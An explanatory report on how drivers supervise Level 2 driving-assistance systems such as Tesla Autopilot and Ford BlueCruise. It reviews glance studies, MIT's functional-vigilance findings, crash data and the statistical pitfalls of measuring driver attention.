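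Officials have worried that some drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) may be unfit to supervise it. In a letter to the company, NHTSA objected to a function that recommends the system when the driver may be too drowsy to supervise it continuously. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency in September 2026 to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The agency's main investigation of Full Self-Driving, upgraded in March 2026, is about how the system performs in poor visibility, not how it monitors drivers.

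Crash reports add little evidence about where drivers look. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) lists three more fatal crashes in which one of the two systems was reported as on, but the federal records are partly redacted. Even complete records would not show where drivers look on the far more numerous trips that end safely.

No published road study appears to have measured where drivers look when using BlueCruise, Autopilot with camera monitoring, or Full Self-Driving (Supervised). MIT's Cadillac recordings are more than seven years old. Ford had put BlueCruise in 1.22 million vehicles by the end of 2025, according to *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (Mixon, 2026), which reports how much customers use the system but not where they look.

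Ford already collects some of the missing data. One of its programmes records, in a random selection of cars, whether the driver is looking at the road and when the car gives a warning. If Ford anonymised and published these records, they could show how often drivers look away and whether they look back at the road for more than a fraction of a second after a warning. But the programme records gaze only while BlueCruise is on, so Ford would also have to record manual driving to find out whether the system changes where people look.

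## Does looking away for longer mean supervising worse?

Even a complete record of where drivers look would not show that looking away is dangerous in a car that steers and brakes for itself. The usual argument that it is dangerous has three premises:

1. In manual driving, drivers who look away for longer are more likely to crash.
2. A Level 2 system sometimes fails to deal with a hazard, and it may give no warning.
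3. Drivers take longer looks away with the system on, so they are more likely to be looking away when it fails.

People draw two conclusions when drivers look away for longer. One is that these drivers supervise worse than attentive drivers would in the same car. The other is that they are more likely to crash than people driving manually, but that risk also depends on how many hazards the car handles by itself.

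### How a longer glance becomes a greater risk

There is good evidence from manual driving that longer glances away from the road are associated with higher risk. The National Academies volume on rear-end events compared drivers who looked away for the whole period from three seconds to one second before impact with drivers who watched the path throughout. The odds of a crash or near-crash were 5.9 times as high for those who looked away. Risk was also strongly associated with the length of the longest glance, the mean glance length and the number of glances over two seconds, but not with the total number of glances. Once the researchers had accounted for those two seconds before impact, how much the driver had looked away in the preceding eight seconds added little to the prediction of risk.

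*How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* compared 24 algorithms for predicting crashes and near-crashes from drivers' glances in the 100-Car Study. Algorithms that used the length of the current off-road glance predicted these events better than those that used earlier glances.

Some arithmetic shows why long glances matter so much. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment and the driver has to look up within *t* seconds. During a glance of length *d*, the driver will look up too late only if the hazard appears in the first *d* − *t* seconds. Over a recording of length *T*, the share of hazards that the driver sees too late is therefore

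Σ max(*d*ᵢ − *t*, 0) / *T*

Take three invented drivers who each look away for 10 seconds out of 50, with *t* = 1.5 seconds:

| Off-road glances in 50 seconds | Time looking away | Hazards seen too late |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1 second | 20% | 0% |
| Five of 2 seconds | 20% | 5% |
| Two of 5 seconds | 20% | 14% |

Lee, Lee and colleagues did a more realistic version of this calculation. They combined glance patterns from an on-road radio-tuning experiment with the recorded movements of cars in 34 crash events from SHRP 2 and 2,475 routine braking events. The radio-tuning patterns produced 2.85 to 5.00 times as many simulated crashes as ordinary driving.

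Shutko and colleagues described the glances of Tesla owners using Autopilot as somewhat similar to those of people tuning a radio. But the three- to fivefold increase in crashes comes from events recorded in manual driving, where nothing slows the car if the driver is looking at the radio. With ACC on, the car would brake for most slowing traffic whether or not the driver was looking, so the same increase can't be assumed for Autopilot.

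### Does two seconds mean the same when the car can brake?

Let *h* be the number of hazards per 1,000 miles, and *q* the chance that the driver responds too late to one. In manual driving, the expected number of crashes is *h* × *q*. With a Level 2 system on, it is

(*h* × *m* + *n*) × *q*

where *m* is the share of hazards that the system fails to handle and *n* is the number of new hazards that it creates, for example by steering towards a barrier. Glance studies tell us only about *q*.

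Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers encounter 10 hazards per 1,000 miles and respond too late to 1% of them when driving manually and 5% when using the system. Suppose the system also creates one new hazard every 2,000 miles.

| | Crashes per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 0.100 |
| System misses 10% of hazards, inattentive driver (*q* = 5%) | 0.075 |
| System misses 10% of hazards, attentive driver (*q* = 1%) | 0.015 |
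| System misses 25% of hazards, inattentive driver (*q* = 5%) | 0.150 |

If the system misses 10% of hazards, the inattentive driver crashes less often than a manual driver but five times as often as an attentive driver would in the same car. So longer glances can be harmful even if the system reduces crashes overall. If it misses 25%, the inattentive driver would crash less often driving manually. Simulations that replay rear-end crashes from SHRP 2 suggest that collision warnings, emergency braking and ACC may together offset almost all the harm from longer glances, but rear-end crashes are the kind these functions are best at preventing.

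By handling some hazards well, driver assistance also changes which ones are left for the driver. Cicchino and colleagues describe two that current systems can miss without alerting the driver. The car may drift out of its lane because the system can't detect the lines, or the car ahead may change lanes and reveal a stationary vehicle that the system doesn't detect.

These hazards leave the driver very different amounts of time. In the federal review of Teslas that hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, the scene had been visible for eight seconds on average in the crashes with video. A single two-second look away would have left plenty of time to brake. But a car that starts 0.9 metres from the lane marking and drifts towards it at half a metre per second crosses it in 1.8 seconds. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot made this kind of steering error in Mountain View, California, in March 2018.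 According to Long Tail Pipe's blog post *Tesla Autopilot danger from “passive vigilance” effect* (2020), the car steered into the wedge of road between the motorway and a left-hand exit, where the wedge ended at a concrete barrier. The driver didn't correct the steering and died.

A driver also needs time to respond after looking up. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, the NASA researcher Stephen Casner says that a driver has about one second to respond when something appears in front of the car. Response times vary widely between people and situations, according to the essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. Someone supervising a Level 2 system may also wait to see whether the car will brake, which a manual driver has no reason to do.

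Even in manual driving, no single limit on how long a driver can safely look away fits every situation. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk* (2023), which used SHRP 2 data, recommends that cars wait longer to warn a driver who is looking away if the road is controlled-access, and ideally warn immediately at junctions. The safe limit also depends on the distance to the car in front. Olleja et al. found that drivers following another car on a highway took slightly shorter looks away when the gap was short, but not nearly short enough to offset the extra risk. ACC can help by keeping a longer gap than the driver would.

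Looking away for more than two seconds is therefore a reasonable warning sign when a Level 2 system is on, but risk is not known to increase at that point. The threshold may be too strict on a motorway with a long gap ahead and too lenient when the car is about to leave its lane.

### 8,729 tricky situations

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman, who had led MIT's data collection, and several co-authors challenged the idea that Autopilot users supervise badly. They proposed judging drivers by "functional vigilance", meaning whether they notice what they need to and choose sensibly when to take over. On this view, a driver who looks at the screen on an empty road but looks back before reaching roadworks is supervising well enough.

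The team examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was disengaged, and annotators found 8,729 "tricky situations". Several people reviewed each one until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time once there was a sign of it. They did not define "in time" as a fixed number of seconds. They classed the driver as functionally vigilant in every case.

Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a breakdown of 8,682 situations, slightly fewer than in the abstract:

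| Driver's response | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before the problem developed | 90.6% | 7,870 |
| Responded in time | 4.5% | 390 |
| Other | 4.9% | 430 |
| Responded late or missed it | 0% | 0 |

This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of Autopilot users, that they often look up at the last moment and grab the wheel. If they did, annotators should have found some late responses among so many takeovers. Fridman acknowledged in the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the result went against what many people would predict from vigilance research.

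It also fits MIT's finding that drivers took longer looks at the screen with Autopilot on. In the later glance study, drivers became more attentive as they approached a disengagement, as they would if they looked away in easy stretches and looked up when they expected trouble. One participant commented below Rei's summary that they had learned Autopilot handled the crest of a hill badly, and that they watched for stopped cars, roadworks and exits.

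But the result is much weaker evidence about how drivers handle failures they do not expect. In nine out of ten tricky situations, the driver acted before there was a problem. Only about 390 situations clearly tested whether a driver could respond after a problem had begun.

The way the team chose its sample is a bigger problem. It started from disengagements, so a driver usually had to take over for a situation to be included:

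| What happens when the system misses a hazard | Would it be in the sample? |
|---|---|
| The driver takes over in time | Yes |
| The driver takes over late but avoids a crash | Yes |
| The driver notices nothing, and another road user avoids the crash | Usually not |
| The driver notices nothing and crashes | Probably, but the data contained no crashes |

To study supervision, researchers most need to find the drivers who miss a hazard without consequence. They would have to search the Autopilot footage for hazards, whether or not anyone took over, and then check where the driver was looking.

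Even if the sample had included every failure, a count of zero would still be compatible with some risk. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent opportunities, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Here that is 3/8,682, or about one missed situation in 2,900. Drivers covered 34.8% of their 323,384 miles on Autopilot, or about 112,500 miles, and met one tricky situation every 13 miles. The data are therefore compatible with one late or missed response every 37,500 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 5,000 miles a year on Autopilot would respond late or miss a hazard once every seven and a half years. Most of these lapses would probably end harmlessly, but there would be a lot of them across hundreds of thousands of cars.

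In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, Edward Niedermeyer objected to how MIT chose its drivers. MIT recruited partly through online forums, and he argues that many Tesla owners there are fans of the company or hold its shares, and would want to show Autopilot being used safely. That concern is fair, but his complaint that MIT screened and trained participants is weaker, because this applied to people who borrowed MIT's cars, and the Tesla drivers were mostly owners. The participant on Slashdot reported thinking about the cameras perhaps 1% of the time, though people may not be good judges of this.

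Fridman and colleagues suggested two reasons for their result: drivers learn the system's limits through use, and tricky situations are common enough to stop them from trusting it too much. If the second is right, a better system could make its drivers less vigilant. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had second-generation or later Autopilot hardware, so the finding may not hold for drivers of newer Teslas, who have seen the system perform poorly less often.

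### Who noticed the teddy bear?

An experiment can avoid the problem of unseen failures by giving every driver the same thing to notice. Cicchino and colleagues did this with the pink teddy bear on the back of an overtaking car. The car made three passes along Interstate 70 in Maryland, and the bear stayed in view two or three car lengths ahead for about 30 seconds each time.

After the drive, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen anything odd about the vehicles in front, and prompted those who didn't mention the bear. They then asked those who remembered it how many times it had appeared. Of the 31 participants, 23 remembered the bear, and 7 of those 23 gave the right number.

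There were three groups:

- 11 people who regularly used a Level 2 system in their own cars drove with the Mercedes's system on. Almost all of them remembered the bear.
- 10 people unfamiliar with such systems drove with it off. They did less well than the regular users.
- 10 people unfamiliar with such systems drove with it on. They did worst.

Cicchino and colleagues conclude that the system helped experienced users notice what was around them but made this harder for new users. They think this is because new users have to concentrate on what the car is doing, while experienced users can leave the steering to it and look around.

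The evidence is better for new users, because one group of them drove the route with the system on and another drove it with the system off. Experienced users drove only with it on. They may have noticed the bear because the system freed their attention, or because people who buy such cars and volunteer for this kind of study are observant anyway. Settling this would have required a fourth group, of experienced users driving with the system off. The groups were also too small for much statistical testing, and the researchers excluded five other volunteers who kept turning the system off when they were supposed to use it.

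The glance data are more surprising. Coders also examined 23 half-minute stretches of each drive in which the bear was not being shown. This is how drivers divided their time in those stretches:

| Where drivers looked | Did not remember the bear (8 people) | Remembered it, wrong number (16) | Remembered it, right number (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 76.9% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Edges of the road scene, sides and side mirrors | 3.5% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
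| Rear-view mirror | 2.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Instruments, centre screen and the rest of the cabin | 17.0% | 17.1% | 18.2% |

The drivers who missed the bear looked inside the cabin no more than the others did. They spent more time staring straight ahead and less time looking around. In one of their two analyses, Anderson and colleagues counted only the forward view as on-road. By that measure, the drivers who missed the bear would appear more attentive than those who noticed it.

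This result shows that the share of time with eyes off the road is a poor measure of whether drivers know what is around them. *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* (Wee, Song and Wolfe, 2026) points out that people can stare ahead while thinking about something else, and that they more often miss things they look straight at when they search a scene with divided attention. The result does not show that looking at a phone is harmless, though. Drivers had about 90 seconds in total to notice a huge pink bear, and a few looks at the screen would hardly matter over that time. They would have much less time to notice a car braking suddenly.

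Drivers who look around are not necessarily looking for hazards, either. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), 27 people drove a simulator for about ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation. With the automation on, they were more likely to look at roadside billboards and to recognise the logos afterwards, so they were taking in the advertising. The researchers suspect that this harms supervision, but they did not test whether the drivers responded more slowly to a hazard.

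Greater awareness might also encourage drivers to take more risks. Cicchino and colleagues cite Mica Endsley, a researcher who drove a Tesla for six months. She reported being more aware of the road with Autopilot on, but also called the system an "enabler" of poor behaviour at the wheel.

### Thirteen events against seven

Crash rates would be a more direct test, if there were enough crashes. In the federal field trial, Russell and colleagues identified 5 crashes, all minor, and 66 near-crashes:

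| Assistance in use | Crashes and near-crashes | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | 13 | 70,340 | 0.18 |
| One of the two | 11 | 50,454 | 0.22 |
| Neither, above 40 mph | 7 | 42,431 | 0.16 |
| Neither, below 40 mph | 40 | 53,360 | 0.75 |

The comparison has to leave out slow manual driving. With it included, the manual rate would be 0.49, and the Level 2 systems would seem to prevent 62% of events. Most of that difference would come from events at kerbs, in car parks and on busy streets, where drivers seldom had the systems on.

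Above 40 mph, the rate with both functions on was 1.12 times the rate with neither. Russell and colleagues tested all three levels of assistance together, allowing for age and sex, and found no reliable difference (p = 0.68). A p-value does not show how large a difference the data could have missed, but a simple confidence interval does. If events occur independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the 95% interval for the ratio is approximately

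exp(ln 1.12 ± 1.96 × √(1/13 + 1/7))

The square root is 0.47, so the interval runs from about 0.45 to 2.8. The true rate with the system on could be anywhere from less than half the manual rate to nearly three times as high. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because one driver may have had several events and the calculation ignores differences in roads and weather.

A trial would need about 480,000 miles with the system on, and the same distance without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 1.5 times as high. That is about seven times the assisted driving in the federal trial and eleven times its manual driving above 40 mph.

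The 13 events are also weak evidence of how well drivers supervised. In the only crash, a driver trying to enter a bus-only toll lane braked, which overrode the system, and hit the gate at low speed. In the twelve near-crashes, the driver braked hard, nine times for a vehicle ahead and three times for one moving in from the side. The system might have avoided some of these without help. A near-crash can therefore mean that the driver was watching closely and didn't trust the car to stop, while a driver looking at a phone might have let the car brake and not had a near-crash.

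No event in the trial resulted from a steering failure or involved a request from the car to take over. But in the researchers' tests before the trial, four of the five models stopped steering if the driver ignored such a request, three of them abruptly. A driver who is not responding to the warnings is unlikely to be ready when the steering stops.

Even a precise ratio close to 1 would not have shown that longer glances are harmless, because the borrowers in this trial looked away for about the same share of the time with the system on as with it off. Testing that would require data on enough crashes and near-crashes among drivers who look away more, such as the owners recorded in Virginia.

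Researchers have also studied warnings, because they are more frequent than crashes. A Swedish project described by Vinnova, the country's innovation agency, found no connection between visual distraction and how often the forward collision warning or lane keeping aid activated. This is weak evidence that looking away is safe, because these warnings can also go off when a driver is watching the road and brakes late on purpose.

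### What a fatal crash can show

Investigations of fatal crashes are the strongest evidence that the chain of events in the argument can happen. Near Williston, in Mountain View and in San Antonio, a Level 2 system failed to avoid a hazard and the driver did not intervene in time. A crash similar to the one near Williston happened three years later, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit another semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida.

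Unlike a crash rate, a crash investigation can also show why a system missed something and sometimes where the driver was looking, as the investigations in San Antonio and Philadelphia did.

Investigators can't work out from these cases how much looking away raises the risk, because they see only the failures, whereas the study of functional vigilance covered almost only successes. Suppose 60% of drivers in fatal Level 2 crashes had been looking away just before impact. If drivers on the same roads normally look away 20% of the time, the odds ratio is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.2), or 6. If they normally look away 60% of the time, the odds ratio is 1, and looking away is not associated with crashing.

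The same mistake is easy to make about experience. The Drive quoted Elon Musk as saying that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users, who have become complacent. That may be true, and it would help balance the teddy bear result. But experienced users drive most of the miles on Autopilot, so they would have most of the crashes even if they were no more complacent than anyone else.

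Investigators also don't hear about the crashes that a system prevented. A driver who looks at a phone while ACC brakes for a queue has nothing to report, but the same look might have ended in a collision in manual driving. To estimate the risk from looking away, researchers would need gaze records with the system on, from both crashes and uneventful drives on similar roads. They would also need the same records from manual driving to find out whether these drivers are still safer with the system than without it.

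## What can these data not show?

More gaze records alone would not show how a Level 2 system changes drivers' attention. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, each study films only a few drivers, and coders often cannot see their eyes. Even a perfect record of where drivers look would not show what they noticed.

### A gap with no effect behind it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has no effect at all on where drivers look. Their eyes are off the road 30% of the time on empty roads and 15% on busy ones, whether the system is on or off. But they like using it on empty roads, which make up 80% of their driving with the system and 30% of their manual driving. The averages are:

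- system on: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27%
- system off: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15% = 19.5%

The system seems to add 7.5 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from the choice of road. Dunn and colleagues found a rise of about that size among owners in Virginia. Their result may still reflect a real effect, but road choice alone can produce a gap that large.

In the invented case, matching removes the false gap completely if researchers know which roads were empty, because drivers look away 30% of the time on empty roads whether the system is on or off. In practice, researchers work from a rough label. If the label is right 80% of the time, drivers on roads labelled empty look away 29.1% of the time with the system on and 24.5% with it off. On roads labelled busy, the figures are 22.5% and 16.5%. Most of the false gap remains after matching because more of the roads labelled empty in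 the manual sample are actually busy.

Covariates, which are extra terms in a statistical model for things like weather and traffic, serve much the same purpose and share this weakness. Anderson and colleagues picked epochs by speed, manoeuvre and whether there was a car ahead, but drivers went straight through a junction in 25% of the epochs with the system on, compared with 15% of those with it off, so they also added the type of junction to the model. Covariates can also remove part of the system's effect. If the system leads people to drive faster, and people take shorter glances at higher speeds, a model that holds speed constant leaves out the change in glances that comes from driving faster.

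Anderson and colleagues say that their study "lacks a true control" and suggest adding cars with no automation. That would remove the choice of when to use the system, but people who buy cars without automation may differ from people who buy Teslas. Assigning the same drivers to use the system on some days and not on others avoids both problems. Cooper and colleagues came close to this by including a weekly day of manual driving.

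Cooper and colleagues compared days of compulsory manual driving with only the system-on part of days when drivers were free to use the system. Their design allows a fairer comparison, with the whole of a free day, including the parts driven manually. Suppose the drivers in the invented case have the system on for 70% of their driving on free days. Then 65% of all their driving is on empty roads, and they look away 24.75% of the time on a compulsory manual day. That lies between the 27% with the system on and the 19.5% when they choose to drive manually, although the system has no effect. Cooper and colleagues found this pattern for most of the behaviours they coded, including texting and signs of sleepiness. Over the whole of a free day, the drivers in the invented case also look away 24.75% of the time (0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 19.5%), so the fairer comparison correctly shows no effect.

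Comparing whole days understates any real effect, because days with the system also include stretches of manual driving. If the system added 5 points while it was on, the difference between days would be only 3.5. Some drivers also ignore or misunderstand the instruction. In Cooper and colleagues' trial, 26 of the 317 videos from compulsory manual days showed the system in use, and the researchers dropped them. If drivers used it on those days mostly on easy roads, dropping the videos brings back a little of the bias that assigning days at random was meant to remove. Drug trials usually keep such cases in their assigned group.

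Recording more driving does not help with this problem. In *Article 39*, a methodological note on its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) safety data, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons separate highways from smaller roads but do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. These comparisons are about collisions, not glances, but the arithmetic is the same. With a billion miles of data, the invented gap would still be 7.5 points, with a very narrow margin of error.

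### How much do 298 epochs tell us?

Epochs from one driver resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an epoch from someone new. Take 298 epochs from 19 drivers, and assume a within-driver correlation of 0.2, which means that a fifth of the variation among epochs comes from differences between drivers. For an average across all epochs, statisticians divide the number of epochs by

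1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of epochs per driver and *ρ* is the correlation. Here *m* is 298 / 19, or about 15.7, so the divisor is 1 + 14.7 × 0.2 = 3.94. The 298 epochs carry about as much information as 76 independent ones.

| Epochs | Drivers | Equivalent number of independent epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 298 | 19 | 76 |
| 2,980 | 19 | 93 |
| 298 | 38 | 126 |

Coding ten times as much video from the same people would add little precision, but filming twice as many people would add a lot, even if half as much video were coded from each. The formula assumes that every driver supplies the same number of epochs, and more precision is lost when a few drivers supply most of them.

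Drivers' habits distort a comparison less when the system-on and system-off epochs come from the same driver, because a person who always looks around a lot does so in both. Mixed models, like the one Morando and colleagues fitted to glances around Autopilot disengagements, allow for such habits. But drivers may also differ in how much the system changes where they look. Anderson and colleagues gave each driver a separate baseline but apparently not a separate response to the system, and they tested the system's main effect as if they had more than 700 independent epochs. If some drivers respond strongly and others hardly at all, the sample for judging drivers in general is 12 people, and the margins of error should be wider.

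In the Model 3 trial, Mueller and colleagues estimate that drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, with a 95% interval of 76% to 78%. This interval is better read as describing the 14 drivers in the trial than drivers in general. For such a narrow interval to apply to drivers in general, the 14 drivers' own averages would need a standard deviation of less than 2 percentage points, which is hard to believe because their reminder counts varied so widely.

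One participant can also account for most of a result. In the last group of the Volvo trial, the odds of driving with no hands on the wheel while using ACC alone seemed to rise by a factor of 2.6 from the first fortnight to the second. Reagan and colleagues found that 87% of this behaviour in the second fortnight came from one participant, who steered with a leg. The 95% interval, from 0.10 to 70, is too wide to show whether the odds rose or fell. A small study that makes many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. Reagan and colleagues report 91 odds ratios and apply the 5% significance threshold to each, so about four or five would be expected to meet it even if nothing had changed.

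Because crashes are much rarer than glances, the federal trial's crash rates were consistent with anything from a large benefit to a large harm.

### Who volunteers?

Recruiting more drivers reduces chance error, but not the bias that arises when the same kinds of people keep volunteering. All 29 participants in the Volvo trial had at least some college education, and 17 had taken or finished graduate courses. Cooper and colleagues accepted only commuters with no at-fault accident in the previous two years. Anderson and colleagues caution that rural drivers may behave differently from the owners they studied.

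If volunteers are more careful than other drivers, the average amount of looking away would be too low. Their effect on the difference between driving with the system on and off is harder to predict. Someone who never touches a phone at the wheel may still not touch one with Autopilot on, which would hide an effect that appears in other people. Recruiting by quota for age, sex and region makes a sample more like the driving public, but does not bring in people who would refuse to have a camera in the car.

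### Missing eyes

Mueller and colleagues' coders could not always see what the driver was doing, and they could see least in the sequences that mattered most:

| Not codable | First-stage reminders (3,786) | Escalated reminders (72) | Lockouts (16 of the 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances | 1,229 (32%) | 42 (58%) | 11 (69%) |
| Hands | 704 (19%) | 26 (36%) | 7 (44%) |
| Other activities | 586 (15%) | 23 (32%) | 7 (44%) |

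In at least 525 of the first-stage reminders, coders could see the driver's hands but not the eyes. Darkness obscures everything in the car, whereas dark sunglasses hide only the eyes, so darkness was far from the only reason coders couldn't see them.

It is less clear why coders lost more of the serious sequences. Drivers may respond more slowly at night. A driver who bends down to find something may also turn their eyes away from the camera, which would help hide the behaviour researchers most want to see. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and if that driver often wore sunglasses or drove after dark, those habits could explain most of the last column.

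The direction of the bias is uncertain too. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review of research on real roads, notes that deaths per mile are disproportionately high at night, so losing dark footage removes some of the riskiest driving. But drivers in the Volvo V60s at Gothenburg looked at the road more at night than by day, so leaving out night driving could make drivers seem less attentive overall than they are.

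Drivers' eyes were visible in 30 of the 72 escalated sequences, and in those 30 the drivers looked at the road about 62% of the time before the first warning. If the drivers in the other 42 never looked at the road, the overall figure would be 26%, and if they always did, it would be 84%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the data alone cannot rule out most of the values in between.

The gaps also leave open whether drivers who look away more are more likely to let a reminder escalate. In Mueller and colleagues' model, every extra 10 percentage points of time spent looking down or over the shoulder multiplied the odds of escalation by 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.44. That is compatible with a substantial link or none. They did find a link between escalation and activities unrelated to driving, but their model included only 30 escalated sequences.

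Mueller and colleagues analysed only the sequences that coders could fully code, and report that the patterns were similar when they included the rest. This gives some reassurance about sequences with partial data, but not about those in which nobody could see the driver's eyes. Researchers can also give extra weight to visible sequences that resemble the missing ones, for example those recorded at dusk with the driver's hands off the wheel. Weighting works if drivers look in the same places in visible and hidden sequences that share such features, but it could not do much with only five codable lockouts.

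Cooper and colleagues recorded only in daylight, and Reagan and colleagues excluded footage that was too dark to code. These limits made their samples more consistent, but the samples provide little evidence about driving at night. Infrared cameras can film in the dark, although sunglasses may still hide the driver's eyes.

### One screen for speed and music

Even when coders can see a driver's eyes, they may not know what a glance was for. Mueller and colleagues filmed the Model 3's central display as well as the driver, but the display can show the speed and the music at once, so they counted every look at it as related to driving. Anderson and colleagues counted looks at a Tesla's centre screen as off the road. The same glance can therefore count as supervision in one study and inattention in the other.

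The ambiguity of screen glances affects the comparison between assisted and manual driving as well as the totals, because drivers also look at the screen to check whether Autopilot is still on. If these checks make up half of an increase in screen glances, a study that counts all screen glances as off-road makes the increase in distraction look twice as large as it is. A study that counts them all as driving-related can miss a real increase.

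Hand movements are ambiguous for a similar reason. The scroll wheels on the Model 3's steering wheel change the set speed and following distance, but they can also control the display, so coders could not tell whether a driver was adjusting the speed or the volume. Autopilot counts turning either scroll wheel as evidence that the driver is engaged, and 554 of the 3,858 reminders ended this way.

When one display shows both the speed and the music, coders cannot tell which the driver is looking at, as they can in a car with a separate instrument cluster. A more precise eye tracker would partly solve this problem, because driving information appears mainly on the left of the display. Logs of what the driver touched, like those from the Mercedes cars, identify the task more directly, but only when the driver touches something.

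### The car changes during the study

A study of "Autopilot" or "Pilot Assist" usually covers several systems that share one name. When dealers updated the Volvos, their paperwork recorded the update but gave few details, so a researcher who knew the cars had to drive one to find out what had changed. In November 2023, more than five years after the second update, Volvo representatives told Reagan and colleagues that the updates also let drivers steer more by hand before lane centring dropped out. That change alone could encourage drivers to keep hold of the wheel.

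The obvious remedy is to split the sample by software version, as in the Volvo trial, but this makes small samples even smaller. The Model 3 trial had 12 versions for 14 drivers, so comparing versions would have meant little more than comparing individual drivers. Updates are less likely to distort that trial's comparison between the first and fourth weeks, because drivers seem to have borrowed the cars at different times over more than a year. A given update would therefore have reached some drivers in their first week and others in their last.

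Researchers could ask a carmaker to freeze the software during a trial. They would then know which version they had tested, but it might be out of date before they published, and the drivers might miss a safety fix. Recording the version for every trip takes little effort and lets later studies pool drivers who had the same version.

In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering all its models with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla had concluded that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. Data collected before the recall, including MIT's published Autopilot recordings, are still good evidence of how people behaved with the systems they had, but the figures may not apply to Teslas on the road now.

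### Cameras, lessons and sponsors

People may drive differently because they know a camera is filming them. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, reviewed 28 studies from many fields. In the nine studies where participants were asked in a comparable way, 15% said they had changed their behaviour because of the camera (95% interval 8% to 23%). In six studies, people seemed to become more comfortable, or to react less, the longer they were filmed.

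The review is weak evidence about drivers. The nine results disagreed widely, and people can change their behaviour without realising or admitting it. The few objective tests used tasks such as hand washing and colonoscopy. Still, the review supports the usual practice of filming for weeks and treating the first days with caution.

Being filmed can shrink a real difference between assisted and manual driving, though it need not create a false one, since the camera is there in both. If people would use a phone for 10% of the time with the system on and 4% with it off, and being filmed halves both, the gap falls from 6 percentage points to 3. The problem is worse if participants guess that the study is about misuse of the system and are careful only when it is on. Herath and colleagues note that people react most when they know the hypothesis, so it helps to describe a study to participants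 in general terms.

The results of a field trial also partly reflect the training its drivers receive. Cooper and colleagues gave their drivers spoken, written and video instructions, an hour's practice on the road and a driving assessment before lending them a car. Few buyers get similar training. Researchers have good safety reasons for training drivers, but they could randomly vary what the training covers and measure how much difference it makes.

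Coders' expectations can influence their coding, and coders also make mistakes, as the corrected Volvo results showed. Cooper and colleagues hid the automation icons and had more than half of the 670 videos coded at least twice. In the Model 3 trial, a second annotator reviewed 30% of the coded sequences.

Sponsors are more likely to influence which questions researchers ask than how coders label video frames. One example is General Motors' 37 mph threshold in the analysis by Anderson and colleagues. They also suggest that Tesla owners may have looked away more because their cars did not monitor their eyes, and they name General Motors' Super Cruise as a system that does. The study included no car with a camera that monitors the driver's eyes, so its data cannot show whether this is right. IIHS paid for the analysis of the Model 3 trial. It also rates carmakers on their safeguards, so it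 has a stake in whether safeguards work.

None of this makes the measurements wrong, and much of the research would not exist without such funding. Open data let people check the results, which is more useful than distrusting them because of who funded the work. Anderson and colleagues put their dataset in a public archive, so anyone can rerun the analysis with a different speed threshold.

### Looking at the hazard and hitting it

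These data measure gaze, which is not the same as attention. This would be true even if coders could always see the drivers' eyes, knew the purpose of every glance and had thousands of randomly assigned drivers.

Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tested the connection between gaze and recognition on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at complicated city junctions while an eye tracker followed their gaze and the car's sensors recorded other road users. A minute after each junction, the drivers tried to pick out the road users from the junction in a set of pictures. Of the road users who mattered for the turn, the drivers had looked directly at 73% but recognised only 36%, so they failed to recognise at least half of those they had looked at. They also recognised 18% of the road users who had never been within 10 degrees of their line of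 sight. Gaze predicted which road users were relevant but did not predict which ones the driver would recognise.

Part of that gap is due to memory. A driver can notice a cyclist, give way and forget the cyclist's appearance within a minute. The researchers acknowledge that the picture test had weaknesses. Checking whether drivers act on what they see would be a more direct test, but researchers cannot stage a likely collision on a public road.

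Glance data cannot show whether a driver who is watching the road will respond to a hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) studied 106 drivers on a test track. After half an hour of nearly faultless assisted driving, the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, and some had been told explicitly what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers expected the car to deal with it.

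A test track has no traffic, and drivers there may assume that nobody would let them get hurt, so the 28% cannot be applied to motorways. It does show that looking at a hazard is not enough to prevent a crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed 54 of the participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing.

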